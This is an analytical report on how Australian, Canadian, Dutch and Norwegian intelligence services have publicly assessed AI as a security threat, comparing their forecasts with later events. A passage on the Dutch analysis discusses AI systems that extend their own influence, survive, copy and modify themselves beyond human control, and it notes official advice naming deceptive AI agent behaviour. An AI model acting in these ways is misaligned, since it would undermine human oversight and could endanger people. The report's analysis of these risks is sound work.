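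ASIO also has less authority on this subject than on spies, because plenty of outside researchers study what social media does to teenagers, while nobody outside the secret services can say much about the A-team. In *From spy chief to sociologist*, Sutton accused Burgess of making questionable claims about social cohesion, trust and values in a lecture later that year. Sutton's complaint was not about AI, but a similar one could be made about the algorithm forecast, because it depends as much on how commercial platforms will behave as on anything ASIO collects in secret.

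Burgess used "will" for all three predictions and attached a condition only to the one about minors. Elsewhere in the speech he used terms such as "likely" and "almost certainly", so "will" could mean that ASIO was very sure about AI, or that nobody had weighed these sentences as carefully.

Press headlines gave AI very different amounts of attention. Riley's trade-press article was headlined *ASIO chief warns AI tech is accelerating security challenges*, while Reuters' headline, *Foreign spies seeking AUKUS secrets, Australia intelligence chief says* (2025), was about AUKUS, the submarine and technology partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. A reader who saw only Riley's headline would have thought AI was the main subject of a speech that was mostly about espionage, violence and sabotage.

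### What became of the predictions in June 2026

Burgess began his next threat assessment, on 24 June 2026, by returning to his prediction that the security environment would become more "dynamic, diverse and degraded" by the end of the decade. He said Australia was "already there". *The changing Australian threat landscape* (Gunaratna, 2026) printed the full speech, in which Burgess did not assess the three predictions about AI.

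Burgess mentions AI once, near the end, when he says that ASIO is "aggressively adopting" new tools and techniques, including AI. In the next sentence he invites listeners to apply for a job. AI had appeared as a threat in three forecasts sixteen months earlier, but here Burgess uses it as an example of how modern ASIO is.

He did return to the subjects of the 2025 predictions, so it is possible to look for AI in each.

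On espionage, Burgess described a case similar to the A-team's. A spy pretending to work for a consulting company made online contact with an Australian who had a security clearance. She paid for two reports on relations with Pacific neighbours, then offered money for inside information on AUKUS, including the technologies of "Pillar 2". Under Pillar 2, the three countries jointly develop advanced military technology, including AI. Burgess did not say whether the spy asked about AI, or whether she had used it to find her target or write her messages. She answered the phone herself when ASIO officers rang her number, so a human carried out at least part of the operation.

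On disinformation, Burgess said that social media amplifies grievances and erodes trust in institutions. He did not mention deepfakes.

Burgess said that people are "all too often" radicalised before they are adults and that the process increasingly takes weeks. The suspects in his sample week included a 15-year-old who wanted to blow up a school and a 17-year-old with a bomb-making manual. He didn't say where the manual came from. The trend matches the forecast but began before it. In February 2025 he had already said that radicalisation could take days and weeks, so the two speeches aren't evidence that it sped up in between, let alone that algorithms were responsible.

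Burgess also described cyber sabotage, where he had never predicted a role for AI. State hackers had broken into an Australian infrastructure provider's network and stolen login details, including those of the IT staff who guarded it. ASIO judged that the hackers were preparing for sabotage. Burgess said he had set up dedicated teams to counter this threat and that the scale of one state's activity was hard to overstate, but he attributed none of it to AI. Four months later, MI5's head said AI was already "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders, according to AFP's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026).

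AI was clearly less prominent as a threat in Burgess's 2026 speech than in his 2025 speech, most likely because he was giving a different sort of speech. In 2025 he set out to describe the future, and almost any account of the future includes new technology. In 2026 he had to speak about the dead at Bondi, Iran's part in arson attacks on Jewish targets, and critics who said ASIO had put too few people on terrorism. He answered the critics by saying that almost twice as many officers worked on counter-terrorism in 2025 as in 2005. With that much to cover, he could easily have left out AI even if ASIO's analysts had not changed their view of it.

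### What other Australian documents add

ASIO's 2023–24 annual report (ASIO, 2024) cannot show whether Burgess's predictions came true, because it covers a year that ended almost eight months before he made them.

ASIO has written more about its own use of AI than Burgess said aloud. It has a policy on automation and AI and publishes a transparency statement, which it reviewed in February 2026. *ASIO* (2026), an ANU Cybernetics web page that tracks changes to such statements, reproduces a passage in which the agency calls itself "human-led" and stresses accountability and oversight. Burgess's phrase four months later, "aggressively adopting", is noticeably bolder. A transparency statement's natural readers are people who worry about surveillance, while a speech also has to impress foreign spies and possible recruits.

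Australia's public warnings about the threat from AI come from another agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend networks. In July, ASD (2026) published advice on AI agents that lists "unintended or deceptive behaviour" among the risks. In September its head, Abigail Bradshaw, told a summit in Canberra that Australia has an early warning system for cyber threats but no formal equivalent for AI, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). She wanted the agencies to work with AI companies to spot risks early.

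In October ASD went further, calling AI an "unprecedented" threat as foreign governments used it to hack networks, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (2026). Burgess had used the same word in June, but to describe the number of threats Australia faced and the harm they could do together. Someone who relied on his speech alone would badly underestimate how much the Australian government worries about AI. The two agencies may divide the subject between them, much as CSIS seems to leave the technical side to CSE.

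Counting mentions of AI only in Burgess's annual speeches misses part of what he tells the public. Corera, Bassi and Taylor (2025), in *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation on Warning Time in the Current Strategic Era*, counted three public speeches in 2025 and thought the frequency "should give us pause". In July he spoke about the cost of espionage, and in November he gave the lecture that Sutton criticised. The summary by the Lowy Institute, which hosted the lecture, *2025 Lowy Lecture* (2025), lists "rapid technological change" among the causes of the new threats.

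### Rogers's speech in Canada

Rogers gave his first annual update on threats to Canada on 13 November 2025. According to the invitation (CSIS, 2025), CSIS streamed the speech on YouTube, and journalists who attended in person could ask questions afterwards. CSIS published the official text as *The Canadian Security Intelligence Service Director's Annual Speech* (2025).

Rogers organised the speech around violent extremism, foreign interference and espionage, and did not mention AI in any of those parts. In the conclusion, in a passage on threats he had not had time to discuss, he said that advances in technology, including AI, "have increased the sophistication of foreign states and other actors".

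Rogers's claim is stronger than Burgess's because he said the change had already happened, while Burgess said in 2025 that it would happen. But Rogers did not name a state or say what anyone had done better because of AI, and his sentence covers AI together with every other recent technology.

| Speech | What the director said about AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess, February 2024 | Nothing | None |
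| Burgess, February 2025 | It will help spies, enable disinformation and bring extremist material to teenagers | The years to 2030 |
| Rogers, November 2025 | It has made foreign states and others more sophisticated | Up to the present |
| Burgess, June 2026 | ASIO is adopting it | The present |

Neither director cited a case to support what he said about AI, though both cited cases for other threats. Rogers also gave figures for those threats. He said that nearly one in ten of CSIS's terrorism investigations included someone under 18, and that CSIS had helped to stop at least 24 violent extremist actions since 2022. He also said CSIS had warned several Canadian companies that buyers in Europe were fronts for Russian agents, and had disrupted potentially lethal Iranian threats against people in Canada.

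CSIS's written report on 2025, dated almost six months later, contains a little more about AI. In it, CSIS links AI to Russian propaganda and names it as a technology Canada must protect. Rogers came close to the second point when he said that spies target companies and universities because they now hold some of the world's most advanced technology, but he gave no examples. His one sentence on AI is easier to quote than the written report, but it is broader than anything there and contains less that a reader can check.

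Both directors used their speeches to report recent events. Rogers mentioned an arrest in Montreal about three months after it happened, and Burgess spoke in June 2026 about operations ASIO had carried out in March. Neither has yet used a speech to report a recent case involving AI.

Diplomacy affects what a director leaves out. BNN Bloomberg's *The diplomacy in what Canada's top spy chose not to say* (2025) reported that analysts saw tact in Rogers's omissions. His text, for example, mentions India only as a country whose repression of critics abroad CSIS had discussed "in the past", but it has a detailed passage on Iran. Directors could leave a country's name out of a sentence about AI for the same reason. Neither director discussed AI systems as a danger in themselves, although MI5's head had done so in October 2025, a month before Rogers spoke.

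### Speeches that deter and reassure

Burgess is open about using his speeches against foreign spies. ASIO cannot arrest or charge anyone, so it looks for other ways to make spying harder. It can get visas cancelled, interview suspected agents openly, complain to a foreign service, or embarrass that service in public.

In a 2024 speech, Burgess described how an ASIO officer had posed online as a promising target for the A-team, then revealed himself to the team's leader and told him to stop. Burgess used the speech to make sure that the leader's superiors would hear of the exchange. If the leader had kept quiet about it, he would now have to explain why. Burgess said he also publicised the case to teach Australians what such an approach looks like.

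Burgess's best evidence that publicity works is the case of a man in Iraq who, he says, directed the firebombing of a Melbourne synagogue on Iran's behalf. After ASIO publicly blamed Iran for the attacks on Jewish targets, the man's Iranian backers "lost their enthusiasm", and he ended up in prison. But Burgess also credits pressure from Australian and local police, so the effect of publicity alone is unclear.

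Publicity may have exposed one team, but it did not make foreign services give up a cheap recruitment technique. The spy in the 2026 speech used almost exactly the method Burgess had exposed in 2024: a false consultancy, paid reports and then a request for inside information. Between those dates, Rogers said that Chinese spies were trying to recruit Canadians through social media and online job platforms.

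A speech meant to deter can be as truthful as any other. The foreign service knows whether ASIO really rang its officer, and a bluff would teach it that ASIO invents things. Burgess therefore cannot easily fool that service, even if it will never correct him in public. No listener is as well placed to check his forecasts about AI, which is a reason to trust his stories more than his predictions.

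AI may be missing from the stories partly because a warning works best when a particular person learns from it that ASIO knows who they are. "We know you used a language model" is a weaker threat, and it would reveal what ASIO can detect.

The directors reassure the public just as deliberately. Rogers told Canadians that his "intent is not to alarm", and that he hoped they would take comfort in the service's work. In Australia the wording has become a formula. In February 2024 Burgess called the threats "serious, but not insurmountable" and the adversaries "sophisticated, but not unstoppable". In December 2025 his stand-in told senators that the threats were "substantial but not insurmountable" and foreign services "sophisticated but not unstoppable" (Noyes (2025), in *ASIO opening statement*). The wording is not much use as a measure of danger, because it barely changed in nearly two years,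 even though the terrorism threat level rose in that time.

Directors may make AI sound more dangerous to warn companies into improving their security, or leave it out to reassure their audience when they have no remedy to offer. Readers therefore can't correct for these motives by assuming that every speech overstates the threat.

Officials outside the annual speeches face the same choice. On 30 November 2026 Canada's government said it had found unauthorised activity in its networks and suspected that the intruders had used AI, according to AFP's *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026). Two days later the head of CSE, Scott Jones, told Canadians that cyberattacks were becoming a regular part of life and there was no reason to panic, as The Canadian Press' *'We are not doomed'* (2026) reported. That is sensible advice, but an official would probably give it whether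 an intrusion was minor or very serious.

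## The Dutch services' joint analysis of AI and national security

On 9 December 2024, two months before Burgess made his three predictions, the AIVD, the MIVD and the NCTV (National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security) published a joint document devoted to AI, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Strengthened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"). The NCTV is a government office that writes threat assessments but is not an intelligence service. The three organisations argue that AI very likely makes existing threats worse but is not a threat in itself.

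Members of parliament had asked for something broader in May 2024. In *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s*, Six Dijkstra, Ceder and colleagues (2024) called on the government to map how AI could threaten society and democracy, and to find out which protective measures would suit the Netherlands. They named automated sabotage, mass surveillance, disinformation and the risk that people lose control of advanced autonomous systems. They also wanted an international strategy against such systems.

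Justice ministry officials wrote in *Beslisnota aanbiedingsbrief analyse van het effect van AI op de nationale veiligheid* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2024) that the analysis meets this request only in part. They left out the point about losing control when they summarised the motion for their minister. The minister then told parliament that the findings would inform any change of course in the Dutch security strategy (Van Weel, 2024, *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*).

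### Method and sources

The Dutch government divides national security into six interests: territorial security, physical safety, economic security, ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order. Each has criteria for measuring damage, such as the number of deaths or the cost. The AIVD, MIVD and NCTV consider how AI could affect each interest, but they don't apply the criteria. They state in an annex that they have not determined how large a threat AI is, and they don't say which harms would be the worst or the most likely.

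The 125 notes cite only published material from newspapers, research institutes, security companies and governments. The analysis is therefore easier to check than an annual report, but it contains little that the services found out themselves. The main exception is a Russian influence campaign that used AI to generate fake profiles on X. The AIVD, the MIVD and the Dutch police helped disrupt it in July 2024, which the AIVD announced at the time.

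### The six interests

Territorial security covers Dutch and allied soil as well as computer networks. The AIVD, MIVD and NCTV say firmly that other states' military use of AI already strengthens the threat. AI can shorten some military decisions from days to minutes or even seconds. At least thirty countries have defences that, once switched on, shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and is working on drone swarms that could overwhelm air defences. The services doubt that Russia can catch up. They still consider Western military technology superior, but think AI could shift the balance.

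The Dutch services are less clear about hackers. Language models can pick out targets, write faultless phishing messages in a language the attacker doesn't speak, and help to write malware. The services also state, citing the NCTV's own 2023 cyber security assessment, that models let people carry out attacks they could not manage alone. Yet they write twice that AI's influence on cyberattacks is not clearly visible. Both statements could be true if few attackers used AI in 2024, or if attacks made with AI looked like any others.

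The Dutch services judged that AI did not substantially threaten physical safety in 2024, because most AI was still digital. They described three ways this could change. Terrorists or criminals could get hold of military AI, though the services saw no sign of this and did not expect it in the next few years. Saboteurs could trick a self-driving car's software into running a red light. AI could also help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon.

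On biological weapons, the Dutch services cite a test by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that the language models of the time could not make them. They also cite researchers who used generative AI to design biologically active proteins that do not occur in nature. The services do not compare the two findings, which concern different routes to a weapon. RAND tested models that give advice, and its reassuring result does not rule out risk from models that design molecules.

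The AIVD, MIVD and NCTV treat dependence on companies and countries as an economic security issue. Large American and Chinese firms dominate AI because it requires so much data, computing power and money, and Europe buys most of its newest AI software from such firms. The services fear that a supplier of essential software could put pressure on the Dutch government, for instance when the government demands better protection of personal data. They cite the conflict between X and Brazil's Supreme Court as an example of a technology company challenging a democratic state.

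The Dutch services worry about foreign states that can force their companies to cooperate, and give China as the example. Such a state could obtain Dutch trade secrets, or use personal data to put pressure on emigrants and their families. In the most extreme case, it could sabotage vital services that run on its AI.

The first big disruption from this dependence came from the American government, whereas the analysis had treated American power over AI mainly as the power of companies. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an American export control decision. Aerdts (2026) told parliament in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* that all users had lost access and that the Dutch government had received no warning. Europe had no model of comparable quality. The restrictions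 had ended by the time of the reply on 31 August, and the state secretary rated the direct effect of losing a single model on Dutch competitiveness as low because enough good alternatives remained.

The Dutch services write least about ecological security. They know of nobody who uses AI to damage the Dutch environment on purpose. They note that generative AI needs a lot of electricity and cooling water, and that the companies involved are reluctant to disclose how much.

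The Dutch services describe the most actual misuse of AI in the area of social and political stability. They write that Russia no longer needs an army of human internet trolls. They also mention a phone message from January 2024 in which a voice like Joe Biden's, probably a deepfake, told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote. They fear that convincing fakes will make people distrust true reports as well.

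In their passage on extremists, the Dutch services separate three questions that other services often treat as one. They judge that AI has probably increased the amount and reach of extremist propaganda on social media, and that there is probably some link between propaganda and radicalisation. But they doubt that AI leads more people to radicalise or commit violence, because what moves someone to act differs so much from person to person. This is more cautious than the later claim by Rhineland-Palatinate's service that AI speeds up radicalisation, and it fits the evidence better.

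The section on the sixth interest, the international legal order, is mostly about the AI race between the United States and China. Investment in AI in 2023 came to 67.2 billion dollars in the United States and 7.8 billion in China. The services expect China to win over other countries with attractive offers of AI technology. They conclude that the great powers will use every opportunity to gain knowledge of AI and deny it to others, including by espionage, sabotage and theft. None of the annual reports is this blunt about the theft of AI, but the joint analysis doesn't describe a case either.

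### The argument that AI only strengthens existing threats

The AIVD, MIVD and NCTV state their central claim in two ways. In the introduction, they write that AI will "probably" strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands. In the conclusion, they drop "nearly all" and write that it "very likely" strengthens existing threats. It makes sense to be surer of the more modest claim, but they attach no percentages to these words, and quoting only one of the two sentences misstates either how sure they are or how much they claim. A year later, the cabinet used the broader version in its letter to parliament, Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025).

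According to the joint analysis, AI reduces the knowledge, time and money needed to hack, forge and persuade, and makes the results more convincing, so existing hackers, spies, terrorists and criminals can do more.

The Dutch services also assume that AI itself is no threat to national security, and that the danger lies in how somebody applies it and what that person intends. Someone can use ChatGPT to summarise a long report or to write phishing messages. The technology behind self-driving cars can make traffic safer or guide a weapon.

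This view has considerable merit. Most of the hostile uses in the analysis are older than generative AI, so a service that knows who was hacking or spreading propaganda before AI also knows where to look for its misuse. This view also guards against treating every new program as a new adversary.

But the premise doesn't cover everything the authors themselves describe. For some of the six interests, they report harm that requires no hostile intention.

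| Interest | Hostile use in the analysis | Harm without hostile intent in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial security | Autonomous weapons, cyberattacks | None |
| Physical safety | Sabotage of cars, chemical and biological weapons | Failure of vital services |
| Economic security | Pressure from suppliers, espionage, sabotage | None |
| Ecological security | None so far | Use of electricity and water |
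| Social and political stability | Disinformation, extremist propaganda | Discriminatory decisions, filter bubbles |
| International legal order | Espionage and theft in the race for AI | None |

In the conclusion, the Dutch services ask what will happen if all of society depends on AI and a system does not work properly. They answer that the consequences could range from discriminatory decisions to the breakdown of vital processes. A careless organisation with good intentions could cause this. The premise could be saved by counting carelessness as a way of applying a technology, but it would then be true of almost any technology and would no longer give a reason to concentrate on malicious people.

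It is also unclear which threats count as "existing." In the passage on hackers, the services write that language models combined with malware form a new kind of threat that could become very dangerous. They also report experts' concern about attacks that AI carries out entirely without a human. Better tools alone don't make hackers a new kind of threat, but a program that chooses its own victims changes what a security service has to look for. The services don't indicate how much a threat must grow or change before calling it a stronger version of the old one tells the reader very little.

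### General AI and the end of humanity

The AIVD, MIVD and NCTV define three ideas about future AI, all of which they treat as hypothetical. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match human intelligence in every field. Artificial superintelligence would exceed it, and people could no longer properly follow how it worked. The "technological singularity" is the moment when AI becomes able to produce still more intelligent AI by itself and escapes human control. The services write that no existing model counts as AGI and that most experts doubt AGI will ever exist. For the experts' views, they cite a 2021 Dutch advisory report and two 2023 articles from technology media.

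On page 5, before any of these definitions, the services reject the most extreme fear about AI. They write that AI will not solve every problem, but that it will certainly not mean the end of humanity either. The sentence is part of an appeal for a balanced view, and no argument follows it.

The Dutch services write that a large language model consists of many billions of numbers, and that it is practically impossible to work out which of them led to a particular answer. They add that as models grow, their developers understand less and less of how they work. The services call this lack of understanding a large and possibly dangerous shortcoming.

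The two passages do not contradict each other outright. A bank can use a model it doesn't understand and still limit the damage by checking its decisions, and ignorance about how a machine works doesn't make a catastrophe likely. But it does make certainty harder to justify. To be certain that a technology will never do something, one needs to understand it, know that it lacks the ability, or have reliable control over it. The joint analysis says that nobody understands the technology. It discusses whether the technology has the ability only in its closing outlook, where it no longer uses the word "certainly".

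### The outlook

The outlook on the last two pages of the main text contains two forecasts. AI that now requires experts and a lot of money will probably become widely available, so more states and groups will be able to misuse it. AI will also probably spread further through the economy, including the physical world, which gives attackers more targets. Neither forecast has a date, so it is hard to say when either would have proved wrong.

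Just before these forecasts, the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV write that people can use generative AI to develop new AI systems, which makes exponential growth possible. This is close to the first half of their description of the singularity, which they called hypothetical, except that people still direct the work. The services don't say how much of that work AI could take over before people would no longer be directing it.

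The Dutch services also discuss loss of control. Some experts fear that AI could take control from people who leave too many important decisions to it, or that AI systems could try to extend their own influence. Systems that could survive, copy and change themselves without help would be harder to control. The services say that no system in 2024 could do this, but that it was not entirely out of the question, and that recent research had shown new models could perform some of the relevant tasks. They call the idea controversial and put the chance that it will ever affect national security at "very small".

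That is a more careful judgement than the one on page 5. A service that believed the chance of disaster was one in a thousand could honestly call it very small, but could not honestly rule the disaster out. This difference matters when the possible harm is the death of everyone.

The services' reason is also temporary, because it rests on what the systems of 2024 could not do. Somebody has to check it again with every new generation of models. The analysis also never examines loss of control under any of the six interests, although it could kill people and loss of life is one of the criteria for physical safety. The method would have allowed this, but the services probably left it out because they assumed that AI is dangerous only through what people do with it.

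### Judgements that later events have overtaken

Several technical statements in the analysis were out of date within two years. The services wrote that everything a chatbot produces, however new it looks, goes back to old data, and that it was an open question whether a model could come up with truly new ideas. By late 2026 AI systems had shown that they could, at least in mathematics, by finding proofs for problems that had been open for decades.

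They also described all AI of the time as "narrow", meaning that it serves a specific skill such as recognising speech. This description was already awkward in 2024, since they discuss models that handle text, code, sound and images together on the next page. In June 2026, Aerdts told parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026) that AI was improving step by step at more and more tasks and would soon outperform many people at more of them.

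The services judged that censorship, lower investment and American limits on chip exports were holding back generative AI in China. These obstacles were real, but DeepSeek's success, which the AIVD noted in its report on 2025, shows that they slowed China less than the analysis suggests.

The most important change concerns cyberattacks. In 2024 the three organisations had not clearly seen any AI influence on such attacks. On 24 September 2026 all three, together with the police, prosecutors and others, signed AIVD's *AI versnelt de dreiging* (2026), which states that AI is speeding up the threat and making attacks larger and more complex, and that attacks will increase. The NCTV's deputy head, Esther van Beurden, admitted that developments were going faster than expected, according to NPO Radio 1's *Veiligheidsdiensten waarschuwen voor cyberaanvallen door AI*. Six weeks later the head of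 the NCTV, Marc Kuipers, repeated the warning and urged executives to put their defences in order quickly, as Nieuws.nl's *NCTV waarschuwt* (2026) reported.

The signatories wanted executives to prioritise cyber security, which gave them a reason to choose strong words. But they had the same interest in warning people in 2024 and did not claim a visible effect then. Part of the AIVD had expected the change. According to the cabinet's letter of December 2025, the AIVD and the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure had predicted in October 2024, two months before the joint analysis, a "transformative" effect on cyber security.

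The services' forecast about ready access to AI was more accurate. In June 2026 the justice minister and a state secretary wrote that freely available models were coming ever closer to the abilities of the most advanced closed ones (Van Weel and Aerts (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd*). The services had predicted this, and it happened quickly.

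### What ministers and the head of the AIVD have said since

Members of parliament asked Van Weel and Aerts about a newspaper report that unauthorised people might have gained access to Mythos, a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. They also asked what part advanced AI plays in the current threat. Van Weel and Aerts replied that both attackers and defenders can use it, which is almost the same premise as in 2024. Asked whether they had enough insight into the theft and leaking of models, they answered that the EU's AI Act obliges developers to supply information. They wrote that this gives governments more insight, but did not say whether it is enough.

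They also reported that officials were studying whether to set up an independent AI safety institute like the British one. The study was due to run until September 2026. Such an institute could test models itself, whereas the joint analysis had to rely on what others had published.

On 4 June 2026, three days after that reply, a parliamentary committee asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop further development. Aerdts replied that the government was not planning for any single scenario and would follow developments closely and adjust its policy. The law sets no limit beyond which AI development is forbidden, although the AI Act places extra duties on the makers of the most powerful models. The services had called the question hypothetical in 2024, but the state secretary did not. The cabinet's letter of December 2025 had already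 described AGI as a breakthrough that the great powers were racing to reach, and did not say that it might be impossible.

The international strategy that Six Dijkstra and the other members had requested reached parliament on 3 July 2026, more than two years after their motion. They had wanted diplomacy against disruptive autonomous systems. Aerdts's summary of the strategy lists prosperity, competitiveness and independence first and safety last.

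The clearest departure from the analysis came from Simone Smit, the head of the AIVD, one of its publishers. She said in a podcast in October 2026 that AI offers enormous opportunities but is also a threat that her service investigates, and that it looks more and more as if AI is "perhaps" even a threat in its own right. Dagblad010's headline, *AIVD-baas waarschuwt voor AI als eigenstandige dreiging* (2026), left out the "perhaps".

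It is unclear what Smit meant. She had just said that AI is being used as a geopolitical instrument, which implies a user with intentions. She may have been thinking of the power that a lead in AI gives a state, which would only stretch the premise of 2024. If she meant systems that act against everyone's wishes, as MI5's head had nine days earlier, she was abandoning that premise. The AIVD's next regular opportunity to explain is its report on 2026, due by 1 May 2027.

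## Forward-looking assessments in Canada and northern Europe

In early 2025 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of CSE, made more exact forecasts about AI than the Dutch services did. Its assessment of threats to Canadian elections covered only threats involving AI, gave a time horizon for most of its main forecasts, and included a chart that converts probability words into percentages. The percentages reflect analysts' judgement rather than statistical calculation.

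### Forecasts about Canada's elections

The Centre's main forecast was that China, Russia and Iran would very likely use AI tools to try to interfere before and during the general election of April 2025. It expected foreign states to use AI mostly for disinformation that would divide Canadians or serve those states' interests. It also made forecasts about hackers and criminals, some covering a longer period.

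| Forecast | Probability word | Chance on the Centre's chart | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Russia and Iran will use AI tools to try to interfere | Very likely | 75–89% | The 2025 election |
| Disinformation or AI-enabled cyber activity will fundamentally undermine the integrity of Canada's democratic processes | Very unlikely | 10–24% | The 2025 election |
| Criminals will use deepfakes and AI phishing against democratic processes | Very likely | 75–89% | Two years |
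| Attackers will use generative AI to deceive politicians, public figures and election bodies | Likely | 60–74% | Two years |
| Attackers will use AI to improve malware aimed at Canadian voters, politicians and electoral institutions | Likely | 60–74% | Two years |
| AI phishing against democratic targets will increase | Almost certain | 90–99% | Two years |
| The threat to later Canadian elections will increase | Likely | 60–74% | None |

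The Centre's summary does not match its published probability scale. The summary gives "very unlikely" as a chance of roughly 10 to 30 per cent, but on the Centre's chart that range ends at 24 per cent, and 30 per cent counts as "unlikely". The difference is small, but it affects the judgement most readers would look for first, which is whether AI could wreck the election.

The forecasts about phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or installing malware) are harder to reconcile. The Centre thought it likely that attackers would start using generative AI to deceive politicians and election officials, and almost certain that AI phishing against democratic targets would increase. It had not yet observed any such attack on an election. An increase in AI phishing can't be more probable than the phishing itself, so the two forecasts are consistent only if "democratic targets"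 includes many people besides politicians and election officials.

The central forecast is ambiguous because it names three states and the Cyber Centre does not say whether it means that all three will try or that at least one will. If each had a 75 per cent chance of trying, independently of the others, the chance that all three would try would be 42 per cent, and the chance that at least one would try would be 98 per cent. Elsewhere the Centre writes that China is only "likely" to use its AI capabilities to spread disinformation among Canadian voters, and that Canadian elections are almost certainly a lower priority for Russia and Iran than American or British ones.

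### The count behind the forecasts

The Centre had better data for its forecasts than most services publish. It found 102 reported cases of generative AI use against national elections around the world, affecting 41 of the 151 elections held in 2023 and 2024 (27 per cent). The previous edition of its report had counted one case between 2021 and 2023. Disinformation campaigns made with AI rose from 7 in 2023 to 53 in 2024, and networks of automated social media accounts rose from 3 to 33.

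Some of this increase comes from the European Parliament election of 2024, which accounts for 27 of the 151 elections because the Centre counted it once for each member state. Researchers and journalists were probably also looking harder for AI in 2024 than in 2021. The Centre believes its total is too low, since some activity goes unnoticed and AI-written text is hard to recognise.

The central forecast was also much higher than the count alone would suggest. If Canada had been a typical case, the chance of anyone using AI against its election would have been about 27 per cent. The Centre put the chance at 75 to 89 per cent for three named states, to which it had traced only about a third of the cases worldwide. It had reasons to go above the average. Canada belongs to NATO, the G7 and the Five Eyes, and people with known or likely links to China had spread disinformation about candidates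 before the 2021 election, though without AI. But these reasons do not show how far above the average to go.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security was less worried about the effect of such campaigns, judging it likely that most foreign AI content attracts little attention in democracies unless popular commentators pass it on. According to German intelligence figures it cites, the 700 fake websites of the Russian campaign Doppelgänger had 800,000 views between November 2023 and August 2024, an average of just over 1,100 per site. In October 2024 Storm-1516 released a deepfake that falsely accused the American vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz of abuse. It gained significant attention only after influential American commentators covered it.

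### Canada's wider cyber forecasts

The broadest Canadian forecast is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026*, which looks ahead to the end of 2026. The Centre's election assessment repeats two of that report's findings on AI, that well-resourced states very likely use AI to process the large sets of data they collect, and that hackers use generative AI to make their deceptions more personal and persuasive. The first finding has a probability word but no time horizon because it describes what states were already doing, so later events can't prove it right or wrong as they could a forecast.

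On 24 June 2026, in a statement on frontier AI, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) cited the same assessment's judgement that AI is lowering barriers to entry. It added a more urgent warning that the newest models can help attackers find and exploit software flaws so fast that defenders, in some cases, have hours to respond instead of the days or weeks they used to have.

In its election assessment seventeen months earlier, the Centre described AI as helping with phishing, malware, data analysis and disinformation, but did not mention finding software flaws. The omission is not a failed forecast, because the document was about elections. However, scoring only a service's published forecasts would miss the developments it did not forecast.

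The Centre also published a ransomware outlook on 28 January 2026, covering the period to 2027 (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Cyber Centre releases Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025 to 2027*, 2026). Ransomware is malware that criminals use to lock or steal data and demand payment. CSE says, without using a probability word, that criminals are using new technologies such as AI and cryptocurrency, and inventing new forms of extortion, to earn more. It adds that ordinary precautions, such as software updates and a second login step, remain the most effective defence. The Dutch counterterrorism coordinator gave companies much the same advice.

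The latest annual report from Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE), *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), covers the year to 31 March 2026. CSE writes that it is monitoring and countering the misuse of AI, which can make attacks more sophisticated and persistent and shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. CSE responded to 3,216 cyber incidents that year. The report breaks these down by type of victim and by who noticed them, but not by whether the attackers used AI.

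One of its cases shows why such a breakdown would be useful. In July 2025 Microsoft disclosed flaws in SharePoint, a program for sharing documents within organisations. The Cyber Centre's investigators found that attackers had sometimes begun exploiting the flaws weeks earlier, so these victims had no warning. CSE does not mention AI in its account of the case. To show that AI is shortening the time available to defenders, CSE would have to compare many such cases from before and after the newest models arrived.

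CSE is developing an AI tool that translates from more than 200 languages into English and French, picks out relevant information from large datasets, and lets analysts ask questions in ordinary language.

### Norway's two assessments

Norway's domestic and foreign services publish their assessments at the same time and divide the subject between them. The domestic service, the Norwegian Police Security Service (PST), looks one calendar year ahead. PST expects in its *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) that foreign states will target Norwegian organisations that year with cyber operations in which AI "plays a key role". The assessment says that AI can help at every stage of a break-in, reduces the need for human operators, and can make a false identity more believable with invented pictures, text or voices.

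This PST forecast gives a deadline, a type of attacker and a type of target, which is more than most services offer on AI, but it gives no probability. PST has a five-term probability scale, from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", but the scale has no percentages and PST applies it only to politically motivated violence. PST defines "likely" as "there is good reason to expect", so if the scale also covered hackers, its "we expect" about AI might mean "likely" or "highly likely".

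PST describes recent cases of other kinds of cyber operation. Pro-Russian hacktivists attacked a Norwegian dam in 2025, in an operation that had little potential for damage but drew a lot of publicity. The Chinese group Salt Typhoon broke into vulnerable network devices in Norwegian organisations. PST gives no case involving AI, so readers can't tell whether it was extending a trend it had already seen in Norway or expecting something new.

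PST writes that Islamist extremists "will" use AI to translate and to make images and videos. It expects some of their material to appear in Norwegian, in which little propaganda exists so far. For attack planning, it writes only that Islamists "may" use chatbots and that right-wing extremists "may" use AI tools, mainly to gather information. This difference in certainty matches the German and Austrian evidence, which was much stronger for propaganda than for attacks.

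The Norwegian Intelligence Service, Norway's foreign intelligence service, finished editing *Focus 2026* (2026) on 23 January 2026. The report has two substantive passages on AI, one on Russian propaganda and one on biological weapons, and neither contains a probability word. In the passage on biological weapons, the service writes that AI combined with advanced biotechnology makes it possible to design new toxic substances and microorganisms. It adds that states could use AI to search genetic data for traits unique to the people or food production they want to harm. The service also writes that China has a considerable capacity to develop and produce biological weapons, but it does not say that China or any other state is using AI for this purpose.

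### Competition, foreign services and autonomous systems

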